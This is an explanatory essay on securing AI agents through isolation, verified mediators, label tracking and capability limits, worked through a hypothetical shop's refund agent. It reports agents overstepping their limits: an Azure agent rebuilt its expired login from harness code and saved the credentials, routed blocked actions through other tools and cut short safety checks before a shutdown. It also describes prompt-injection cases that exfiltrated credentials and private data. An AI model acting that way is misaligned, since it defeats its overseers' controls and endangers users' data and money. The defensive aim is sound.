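- **The network software** was ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could have disrupted messages, but could not have forged commands without the encryption keys.
- **Device drivers** caused the project's worst delays, since proving them correct would need accurate models of hardware that manufacturers seldom provide.
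- **The hardware** had to behave as the proofs assume. Attacks that exploit physical defects in memory chips fall outside them.

The proof for the startup program that hands out the tickets covered a precise model of the program, but not its code. The proofs about the code that carries messages between components assumed well-behaved code at both ends, so they didn't cover messages across the boundary between trusted and untrusted components, where the project needed them most. Rockwell Collins notes that the proofs don't apply when the other end is an untrusted Linux partition, and that such messages need extra checks.

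In its final assessment, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team found no failures of isolation in the verified components. Cofer and colleagues helped build the system, so they had reason to choose a favourable passage, but the Red Team's job was to break the system. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since combined seL4 with its mission software for drones and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft.

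### A verified layer that customers can rent

A partly verified isolating layer has also been in commercial use since June 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is aiming its new servers at AI agents. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Saidi, an AWS vice-president, describes the engine, a small program in the servers' hypervisor that controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of customers' virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor, which is unverified, has to go through the engine to reach them.

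The proofs run to about 330,000 lines, according to Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. They establish that the engine follows its specification, makes no memory errors and always finishes what it starts. They also show that operations on one virtual machine don't alter another's private data. For confidentiality, the proof compares two states of the whole system. In simplified form, it establishes that

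s₁ ≈ s₂ ⇒ step(s₁) ≈ step(s₂),

where s₁ ≈ s₂ means that an observer outside the virtual machine can't tell the two states apart. If the states differ only in one machine's private data, they still look the same to the observer after the engine's next operation, and therefore after any number of operations. The exceptions are disclosures that the specification permits.

Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but the proofs cover only part of one component. They cover the operations that create, run and shut down virtual machines, but not yet the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers hardware signals to each machine. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. At launch, AWS planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until customers or independent reviewers can repeat the check,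 the shop would have to rely on AWS's claim that the proofs are valid.

The guarantee also applies only between virtual machines. If the shop kept the harness and the payment token in the same virtual machine, the engine would not separate them, even if it were completely verified.

### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Designers of agent products have to give the model something to work on, so they must choose what to leave inside the isolated environment. Anthropic compares three arrangements in its May 2026 account.

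| Product | Isolation | What stays in reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Short-lived container on Anthropic's servers | The container's contents, which last for one session | No access to the user's own files and no lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Operating system sandbox on the user's machine | Files in the workspace, and more if the user approves it | The user must understand the commands they approve |
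| Claude Cowork | Full virtual machine on the user's machine | The folders the user has shared, plus any connected tools | The time to start a virtual machine, and less visibility for security software |

Running the agent in the server container puts the least at risk, but this doesn't work for someone who wants an agent to reorganise a project on their own laptop.

Claude Code originally asked the user before every command, file change or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A sandbox added later lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace without asking, but blocks the network by default. This cut the number of permission requests by 84%. A program outside the sandbox still decides which commands run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user could lead that program to run a command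 without any isolation.

Anthropic built Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge the agent's commands. Its virtual machine can access only the shared folders, and the user can make a folder read-only or prevent the agent from deleting anything in it. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

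### Why Anthropic moved parts back out

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop (the part of the harness that calls the model) also ran inside the virtual machine. This removed Claude Code's weakness, because no program outside could grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails to start, the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault.

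Anthropic calls the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. This is convincing for the code but less so for the loop, which handles model output and untrusted text on a computer that holds the user's other files. If the loop has a flaw, the virtual machine no longer protects those files from it. Anthropic gives no measurements of this risk.

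Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that offer tools to the agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Inside the virtual machine, they were harder to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some needed to reach databases or other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which to allow. This weakens the isolation more than moving the loop did, because requests to these servers reach the user's computer without passing through the virtual machine, so the premise that every path passes through the isolating layer no longer holds for these tools.

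### Azure's harness, out of the agent's reach

Microsoft also separated the harness from the code it runs, but did so to protect the harness. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes the first design of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. That design kept the harness, the credentials and the model's code on one machine. In an early test without an attacker, the agent's temporary access to GitHub expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later use. Microsoft concluded that an agent can get round any control that it can inspect or change.

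In the new design, the harness runs in a separate trusted environment. Each agent has its own microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, where the model's code and tools run. The agent can install software and start programs inside the microVM, but the boundary blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, and the agent can't change the rules.

The tools in the microVM still have to log in to other services. When a tool asks for a credential, it receives a single-use placeholder that is useless elsewhere. The tool attaches the placeholder to its request, and a proxy outside the microVM checks whether it matches the current tool call, the destination and the approved operation. For example, a placeholder for updating one branch of one code repository can't be used on another repository. If the placeholder matches, the proxy replaces it with a real, short-lived credential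 and forwards the request, so the code in the microVM never holds a real credential.

This protects only the credentials used for logging in. A file that the agent needs to read may contain a password, and the agent once saved a customer's password to its memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them. Isolation also doesn't prevent the agent from making bad decisions with access it is meant to have. The agent once shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five required safety checks. For now, Microsoft's engineers block all deletions and require a person to approve every other change.

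Microsoft also found that the agent could sometimes carry out a blocked action through a different tool, so the premise about paths failed in those cases. The August article describes a boundary that blocks connections by default, but Microsoft's product documentation in June offered three network modes and made "Unrestricted" the default, although it recommended that mode only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. Customers should therefore check their own settings.

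### Moving the payment token

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Training against prompt injection didn't help because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that the only dependable defences here are limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data.

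The shop can apply the same lesson to its payment token by moving the refund engine to its own virtual machine. Its engineers delete the token from the harness's settings file, cancel it because copies may remain in backups, and store a new one in the engine's virtual machine. The harness can then send the engine only an order number and an amount. This removes the arrow from the harness to the token in the graph, so every path from the model to the money passes through the engine and its €100 limit. The money within reach falls from €1,500,000 back to €200,000, and its invisible part falls from €1,300,000 to zero.

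The €200,000 limit now depends on the isolating layer, which has become part of the trusted computing base for that limit. It also depends on the harness having no way around that layer. For example, if the harness holds an administrator's credential for the shop's cloud account, it could copy the engine's disk and read the token. The engine's security also matters more than before, because a flaw in the software beneath its proof, like the one in the Lean runtime, could expose a token that still permits payouts. Limiting the token to refunds would remove that last danger.

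Moving the token does nothing for the 50,000 customer records, which can still leave by email.

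## Checking what the unverified side sends across the boundary

The harness can no longer read the payment token, but it can still send the refund engine an order number and an amount. An attacker who controls the model can send 2,000 valid requests, and the shop loses €200,000. The rebuilt helicopter had the same weakness, because its compromised camera could still report a plausible false position. Isolation only determines which channels exist, so another component has to decide which requests to carry out.

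A mediator is a component outside the model that checks every request and can refuse it. The refund engine is already the mediator for payments. The table shows what a mediator may need to check, using a refund as the example.

| What to check | In a refund request | What can get through otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which customer the agent is answering | A refund on somebody else's order |
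| Operation | Whether the request is for a refund or something else | Any action the credential permits, such as a payout |
| Arguments | Whether the order exists and the amount is within €100 | A refund of €10,000 |
| History | What the engine has already paid, on this order and today | 2,000 valid refunds in one afternoon |
| Origin of the data | Whether the order number comes from the shop's records or from an email | A refund that the email's author chose |

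The mediator has to get facts such as the customer's identity from a source the model can't alter. If the engine took the identity from the model's request, an attacker could name a different customer. Programmers faced similar problems long before language models, whenever they linked verified code to unverified code.

### Verified code with unverified neighbours

*Sound Modular Verification of C Code Executing in an Unverified Context* (Agten, Jacobs and Piessens, 2015) addresses the problem for C, where a bug in one part of a program can overwrite the memory of any other part. In the paper's example, a verified function finds the median of a list by copying the list, calling an unverified function to sort the copy, and picking the middle value. The proof assumes that the sorting function sorts the copy and leaves the original unchanged. If the sorting function has a bug, the verified function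 may return the wrong median or leave the original list damaged.

Their tool rewrites the verified code so that it checks such assumptions at each crossing:

- When unverified code calls a verified function, the function checks its precondition, the condition that its proof assumes about the input.
- Before verified code calls out, it computes a checksum of its own memory, leaving out any memory it has handed over. When control returns, it computes the checksum again and stops the program if the two differ.
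- It also checks that the outside function delivered what the proof assumed, such as a sorted list.

Agten and colleagues prove two theorems about the rewritten code. The safety theorem shows that the verified module never performs an invalid memory operation or reaches a false assertion, no matter how the unverified code breaks its promises, as long as it doesn't crash. The precision theorem shows that the checks don't change the module's behaviour when the unverified code keeps its promises.

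The module may still stop without giving an answer. The checks also let unverified code read the module's data, because reading doesn't change anything the proof relies on. Checks like these could protect a running total of refunds but not keep a customer record secret.

An attacker who exploits a memory error in the C program could overwrite the stored checksum itself, so the module also has to keep its checksum and local variables in private memory, which some processors and hypervisors provide.

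Leaving aside the overhead of that private memory, the checks slowed realistic applications, including two password-checking modules for the Apache web server, by less than 4%. The slowdown depends heavily on how often the program crosses the boundary. One test program called across the boundary for memory once for each of 10,000 items and ran almost 9,000 times slower, because every call triggered a new checksum. Requesting all the memory at once cut the slowdown to about 36 times. The shop's engine crosses its boundary only once or twice per refund, so thorough checks are practical there.

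### Refusing an action before it happens

Some harms are complete by the time a function returns. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of outside code that must not access the password file or the network. A check on return could reveal that the code had broken this rule, but the passwords would already have been sent out. The paper uses F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

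Their framework has checks in two places. Contracts at the function boundary test the arguments and results that pass between verified and unverified code. A monitor checks each input or output operation before the unverified code can perform it, and refuses any that the policy forbids. The monitor records earlier operations, so the policy can depend on them. In their main example, a verified web server hands each request to an unverified handler, which may read only from files it has opened itself in one particular folder. The contracts use the same record to check, for instance, that the handler has not already answered the request.

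One proof shows that the linked program obeys a stated rule about its whole sequence of operations, whatever the unverified code does. A second proof shows a stronger property, that linking with arbitrary code gives an attacker no more power than linking with code that respects the original, stricter interface. Both proofs assume that the unverified code is written in a restricted part of the same language and can reach files and the network only through the monitored library. The guarantee would not cover a handler that could call the operating system directly.

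### Memory that the other side can't change

Checksumming at every call takes a lot of computation, and *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) avoids it for part of the problem. The paper deals with references, which are pointers to memory whose contents can change. Sharing a reference also shares everything reachable from it, and the other side can keep the reference for later use.

In one system, every new reference starts out private, and the programmer can permanently mark it as shareable. Before the program runs, the proof checker ensures that only shareable references pass to unverified code and that shareable references point only to other shareable references. Unverified code therefore can't reach a private reference, and a theorem about the system guarantees that private contents are unchanged after any call to unverified code. These labels add no run-time overhead. Other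 assumptions, such as that unverified code returns a sorted list, still need a check while the program runs.

One of their examples is an automatic grader that runs a student's sorting program. The student's code can rearrange the shared list in any way, but it can't alter the grade, which is stored in a private reference. This guarantee depends on a language in which code can't create a reference to memory it was never given. C code can do that, so the 2015 scheme needed protected memory.

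### Capability containment

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies similar ideas to agents. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a website. Let D be that declared set, and let Π(τ) be the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in τ, the record of one run. The skill has capability containment if

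Π(τ) ⊆ D

for every run.

Like Moon and Varshney, Metere proves nothing about the language model and treats it as an adversary that may request anything. Three methods cover the rest of the system. A script analysis computes an upper estimate of the effects the scripts can have. All of the model's tool requests pass through a dispatcher function, which accepts only those whose capability is in D. A solver searches every session up to a fixed length for an effect that the audit log doesn't account for. In Metere's worked example, the script analysis showed that a skill for summarising web pages also wrote files, which its manifest didn't mention.

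The argument depends most on the assumption that every request passes through the runtime, the program that runs the skill, before it reaches another system. Metere considers this true of every harness that uses the skill format, but earlier incidents give reason for doubt because Microsoft's agent could sometimes carry out a blocked action through a different tool. The argument also depends on the script analysis missing nothing and the runtime being correct. Somebody has to confirm, by inspection or with another tool, that no code bypasses the dispatcher.

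The published proofs are sketches, and they do not establish containment as defined. Π(τ) includes requests that the runtime refused, so a model could break containment just by asking for an undeclared payout. The sketch supports a narrower claim, that no undeclared request from the model reaches another system, which is what a shop would care about. The default software also provides weaker evidence than the theorems require, because it searches scripts for known text patterns instead of running a sound analysis and enforces the dispatcher's rule with a run-time check. Stronger tools can replace these parts, but the default version is tested rather than proved.

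Even complete proofs would not limit amounts, because containment concerns only kinds of action. One refund and 2,000 refunds give the same Π(τ). In Metere's design, a skill that reaches the highest level of verification no longer needs a person's approval for irreversible actions on its list. For the shop, that would remove human approval for refunds, the action that costs it money.

Metere also argues that a hijacked model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per request. With three capabilities (looking up orders, sending email and requesting refunds), that would be 2 bits. But the formula counts only the model's choice of capability, not the arguments, and the text of a single email can hold a whole customer record.

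### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control checks a call's arguments by tracking where each piece of data came from. Every value has a label, and a value computed from several others combines their labels. Suppose U marks untrusted data and S marks secret data. A customer's email has the label {U}, an order record has {S}, and a reply that the model writes after reading both has {U, S}. A mediator can then refuse a payment if its order number is labeled U, or refuse an email to an outside address if its text is labeled S.

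Such labels stop being useful if a model reads everything in one conversation, because all its later output carries every label. Designers therefore often divide the work between two models, as the shop did with its summariser. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values to a privileged model, which plans the task and calls tools without reading that text.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares two 2025 systems that combine this division with labels. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program for the user's task, and a special interpreter runs it while tracking labels. FIDES comes with a proof about one particular agent loop, and the proof holds for any set of tools. By design, FIDES does not track how a secret affects which path a program takes. CaMeL can run far more varied programs, but nobody has proved a comparable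 theorem about it.

### A harness with a proof

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to get both the flexibility and the proof. Its interpreter, written in Lean, is also the harness that calls the model. Each conversation with the model has its own label, which covers everything sent so far. A program can start a separate copy of a conversation or clear it, so the programmer can write the division between two models instead of relying on one fixed by the system.

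The central theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that data above a certain level can't affect what an observer at that level sees. In simplified notation,

c₀ ∼ₘ c₁ ⇒ Dₘ(c₀) ⌣ Dₘ(c₁).

c₀ and c₁ are two starting points that look the same to an observer at level m. Each consists of a program with its data and conversation. Dₘ gives the probabilities of the outcomes as that observer sees them. The symbol ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities could be made equal by assigning outcomes to the runs that never finish. Runs that a label check stops count as never finishing. For example, suppose c₀ and c₁ differ only in the contents of a secret customer record. If 2% of runs from c₀ and 4% of runs from c₁ never finish, the observer's two distributions differ by at most the average, 3 percentage points.

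The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs the model writes while the agent is running. It relies on Lean, on correct labels at each data source, and on the unverified code that contacts the model over the network. It also treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, but the shop's email and payment providers are outside companies.

Strict labels would stop the shop's agent from doing its job. Whether a customer deserves a refund depends on the complaint, which is untrusted, so every refund would be labelled U. To get round this, LLMbda lets the program explicitly relabel a value as trusted, which is called endorsement. For example, the quarantined model might read a complaint and return one of eight categories, which the program then endorses. The customer can influence which category comes back, and so pass on at most 3 bits, but can't insert new text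 into the rest of the program. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value as trusted never makes a secret public. However, if one category is "refund due", a dishonest customer will try to get the complaint put in it.

### What happened in the banking tests

The team built an agent in LLMbda and ran it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. They tested 16 tasks with 9 attacks on each, three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent first writes and corrects its program against simulated tools, so that no outside text can shape the program, and then uses the benchmark's own tools.

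Two attack attempts succeeded, both using the same attack on the same task with GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents and the agent's program had endorsed them. Without endorsement, the label check blocks this attack but also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

The label checks are less effective than two successful attacks in 1,296 runs would suggest. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the agent's program would never contain the tool that the attack needs, so most of those attacks would fail without any labels. In the 423 runs of the other 47 pairs, the success rate is about 0.5%. The attacks were also a fixed set from the benchmark, not adapted to this agent.

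The team also ran CaMeL on the same tasks, without attacks, to see how much ordinary work each system could complete.

| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Turning on the policy checks cut CaMeL's completed tasks by almost half, but CaMeL then resisted the attack in every attacked run that finished. The LLMbda agent did about as well as CaMeL without its checks. This comparison is less clear than it looks in the table, because the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data, and LLMbda's own designers ran both systems. With 16 distinct tasks, the margins of error are also around 20 percentage points or more. Still, Garby and colleagues point to a similar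 fall in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. The loss therefore seems to come from strict policies in general, not from one faulty design.

### Where label tracking ends

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leave CaMeL despite its labels, and they write that a guarantee from tracking "holds only where the tracking reaches". Inside the interpreter, a secret could influence a value without that value receiving the secret's label. Outside it, an ordinary loop restarted failed runs and kept no labels. Whether the policy stops a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal a little about that secret, and repeated restarts can reveal more.

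The same limit would apply to the shop's order database. If the agent copies a customer's claim into the order notes and the database stores no labels, a later session could read the claim as the shop's own record. The shop could prevent this by storing a label with each note or treating every note as untrusted, provided its engineers remember that untrusted text can re-enter the system through the notes. LLMbda's theorem wouldn't reveal the problem if they forgot, because the database would be outside the program it covers.

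### When the mediator is itself a model

Fixed rules can't judge whether an email is meant to manipulate the agent or whether a refund fits the customer's complaint, so some designers give these decisions to a second language model. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer that controls everything an agent reads, remembers and does. Most of its checks are fixed rules, but one model screens incoming text for manipulation and another judges doubtful actions that the rules can't settle.

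Zou and colleagues' threat model leaves both classifiers out of the system's trusted computing base. Their later discussion of limitations includes them, because the classifiers' decisions directly affect what reaches the agent and which actions go ahead. The later account is correct. They add that nobody has yet established how well these classifiers withstand attack in this role. The paper describes an architecture and leaves measurements of its security to future work, so it has no figures showing how much this matters.

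How much a model weakens a mediator depends on what its approval can do. Let R be the requests that fixed rules allow and M those that the model approves. If the model can only veto, the system carries out requests in

R ∩ M ⊆ R.

Any limit the rules guarantee then holds even if an attacker completely fools the model. But if the rules pass a set E of doubtful requests to the model and accept its decision, the system carries out R ∪ (E ∩ M). A fooled model can let through everything in E, so every guarantee about those requests depends on the model. AgentKernel's second classifier works this way, although separate limits on files and network connections still apply to the tools.

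The shop could therefore add a second model that can veto refunds without weakening any limit, but it shouldn't count on the extra protection, because the second model would have to read the same email that fooled the first. If the second model misses 1% of malicious emails and the misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

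### A limit of €2,000 a day

Most mediators for agents judge one request at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one of those studies, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single result, and the review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating.

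The shop's remaining problem with money is also one of accumulation, and it makes two changes to the refund engine. The engine now sends refunds only to the payment method that the customer originally used. It finds that method in the payment records, and the request has no field in which the model could name another destination. The engine also keeps a running total T of the day's refunds inside its own virtual machine, where neither the model nor the harness can reach it. It pays an amount a only if

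T + a ≤ 2,000,

in addition to its existing checks, and it adds a to T before it contacts the payment provider.

The proof of the daily limit is short. T starts each day at zero. The engine accepts a refund only after checking that T will stay at or below 2,000, and a refused refund leaves T unchanged. So whatever requests the model sends, and in whatever order, the shop loses at most €2,000 a day in refunds, or 20 refunds of €100 each.

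The original theorem, that no order receives more than €100, doesn't limit the total refunded in a day. It holds whether there are 20 wrongful refunds of €100 or 2,000, as long as each goes to a different order. To enforce a daily total, a mediator has to keep track of what it has already paid that day.

Where it keeps that memory matters as much as the rule. If the harness kept the total, an attacker who got the harness to run the wrong command could reset the total to zero. The student's grade had to be in a private reference for the same reason.

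The engine must finish checking one request and updating the total before it starts on the next. Otherwise, it could check two €50 requests against the same total of €1,950 and approve both, bringing the day's refunds to €2,050. The total also has to survive a restart. A limit that resets at midnight would let an attacker take €2,000 just before and €2,000 just after, so a total over the previous 24 hours is safer. The new proof assumes that the engine's clock and storage work correctly and that every payment goes through the engine.

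The shop's total loss depends on how soon somebody notices the attack, since ten days at the €2,000 daily limit could still cost €20,000. The limit also makes an attack easier to notice, because the shop normally refunds a few hundred euros a day and reaching €2,000 is a strong sign that something is wrong. An attacker could still use up the limit on purpose and leave honest customers without refunds, so the engine sends any refund it refuses because of the limit to a member of staff.

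## Choosing which capabilities to grant

The refund engine now limits wrongful refunds to €2,000 a day, but the agent can still email out all 50,000 customer records, and the engine cannot prevent this. The shop has to decide which capabilities its agent needs, and in what form.

### A procedure

1. List the effects the agent can cause, directly or through other components. Don't list the names of its tools.
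2. For each effect, assume that the whole unverified side is working for an attacker, and write down the worst result.
3. Ask whether anyone could undo that result.
4. Ask whether a verified mediator could limit the effect, whatever the model requests.
5. Withhold the capability, narrow it, require a person's approval for each use, or grant it.
6. Consider the remaining capabilities together. If a combination allows something that no single capability does, go back to step 5.

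A list of tools can leave out effects that the tools' credentials allow. For example, the credential behind the shop's "send reply" tool may also allow automatic forwarding of incoming mail, which needs a separate entry.

The worst-case assumption in step 2 covers mistakes as well as attacks. OpenAI's guide for security managers likewise advises that authorization and policy controls should still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. The probability of a mistake or attack matters only later, when the shop weighs the size of a limit against its benefits.

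For step 5, the shop withholds whatever the job doesn't need. If the job needs only part of a capability and a program can recognise that part, the shop grants only that part. Human approval suits rare cases that a person can judge but a program can't. The shop grants the rest if it could bear the worst remaining loss. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar gate, which sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do. The gate applies rules that deny an action first, then rules that allow one, and leaves the remaining actions to a person, so a broad permission can't override a specific ban. The paper doesn't measure how well the gate works.

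### The shop's choices

| Effect | Worst result | Can anyone undo it? | Possible limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds | €2,000 a day in wrongful refunds | Partly, if customers return the money | The refund engine already enforces one | Grant |
| Read customer records | An attacker obtains all 50,000 | No | Only the records of the customer being answered | Narrow |
| Send email | Any text to any address | No | Only the address stored with that customer's order | Narrow |
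| Forward incoming mail | A stranger receives all future mail | No, although the shop can stop it | None needed | Withhold |
| Answer a customer who writes from an unknown address | An impostor receives a customer's data | No | None, since a program can't tell who is genuine | Require approval |

To enforce the two narrowed capabilities, the shop writes a small gateway program that holds the database and email credentials and, like the refund engine, runs in its own virtual machine. When an email arrives, the gateway finds the customer whose stored address matches the sender's and ties the whole session to that customer. The model can then read only that customer's orders and send email only to the stored address. An impostor can easily forge a sender's address but won't receive the reply. The gateway is new code, so the shop has to test it or, better, prove that the few lines that compare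 customers are correct.

### The lethal trifecta

Step 6 is easy to skip, because each choice in the table looks reasonable by itself. The best-known test for a dangerous combination comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three ingredients:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could influence
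- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data away

If an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content, and send data out, an attacker who supplies some of that content can get the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this kind of theft. The shop's original agent had all three.

Willison reasons that a model can't reliably tell which instructions to follow, because it receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Some suppliers sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that inadequate for security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. A paper that he describes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) supports this view. Its 14 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published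 defences with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Willison therefore advises removing one of the ingredients. In later posts, collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he identifies the outbound channel as usually the easiest to cut without making the agent useless. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests with fixed rules. The model remains as open to injected instructions as before.

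Completely preventing an agent from sending data out is difficult. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a page it had already opened linked to. Ayush Paul, a researcher, showed that an attacker could arrange links so that the model's choice among them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the tool's permission to follow links from pages it had opened. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email the user's own inbox without approval, but a message can contain an image stored on someone else's server, and opening the message can send data to that server.

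The shop's restricted email capability has the same weakness. An attacker who forges a customer's address won't see the reply but could still influence its contents, and an image or link in the reply could send the customer's details elsewhere. The gateway therefore has to send plain text and remove every link that doesn't lead to the shop's own site.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

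- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta borrowed the form of its rule for agents from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which allows browser code to combine at most two of three risks: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser team can remove one of these risks by rewriting its code in a safer language, but language models have no equivalent fix yet, so Meta's rule can only restrict what the agent reads and what it can reach.

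Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. Or it could write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after a person has checked it, which removes C.

Property C covers refunds and deletions as well as outgoing data. Willison welcomed this because the trifecta covers only data theft, but soon objected in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. For example, the shop's agent could waste €2,000 a day on refunds without reading any customer records. Meta might reply that a refund engine is a sensitive system, which would give the agent property B as well, but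 the rule's wording doesn't settle this.

An agent without property A can also be dangerous. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could access and change a sensitive system, and Crane's account involves no attacker. The Rule of Two would have allowed that agent to run. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. Neither test measures amounts, so an agent that can read one record counts the same as one that can read 50,000.

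### An agent that needs all three

A support agent has to read strangers' email, look up private orders and send replies. Meta requires such an agent either to start a new session with an empty context or to be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

Granting different capabilities at different stages of the work sometimes helps. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This doesn't suit the shop, because the agent has to read the order before it can reply.

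The shop can instead narrow the properties until no attack can pass through all of them. In one of Meta's own examples, a travel assistant reads the web and knows private details about the user, but it can make web requests only to addresses from trusted sources. Meta counts this assistant as having only A and B, so the count depends on judging when a property is narrow enough to ignore. Meta's underlying question, whether an attack can get from the untrusted input, through the private data, to an outside effect, is more useful than the count.

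For the shop's records, the answer is now mostly no. The agent still nominally has all three properties, but each session contains private data only about the one person the agent can write to. This holds only if the harness starts a fresh session for each email. Otherwise, one customer's order could remain in the model's input while it answers the next customer. For refunds, the answer is still yes, but the engine limits what an attack can achieve. No program checks whether a reply is true, so a hijacked agent could still give a customer false information.

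Better models and filters may eventually make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action before the agent takes it. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable safeguard.

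This is a large improvement on the defences of 2025, but it doesn't set a limit. By the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, even 720 independent trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and these trials weren't independent because they repeated 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when it seemed to have good reason to install it. The shop can treat results like these as evidence that attacks are less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce the damage a successful attack could do.

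### What a person's approval is worth

Meta's fallback is supervision, so it matters how good that supervision is. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code in May 2026, and the rate had reached 97% by August. A high rate alone is little evidence of how good the supervision is, because most requests are for safe commands, which a perfect reviewer would also approve.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands,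 regardless of session length.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own systems might be more careful. But low stakes don't explain the decline over the session as easily, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start.

The type of request may also matter. In real use, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap is probably due to taste, since users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. Even so, a person is more likely to think about one substantial request than about each of many small ones.

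If the shop's staff had to approve every refund and were no more alert than the testers, they would catch about three of the 20 wrongful refunds that an attacker could request in a day, so the shop should not treat approval as a limit. Approval works better for the unknown-address cases, which come up a few times a day. Staff should also see the order history itself, not the agent's summary, because the email the agent read may have influenced the summary.

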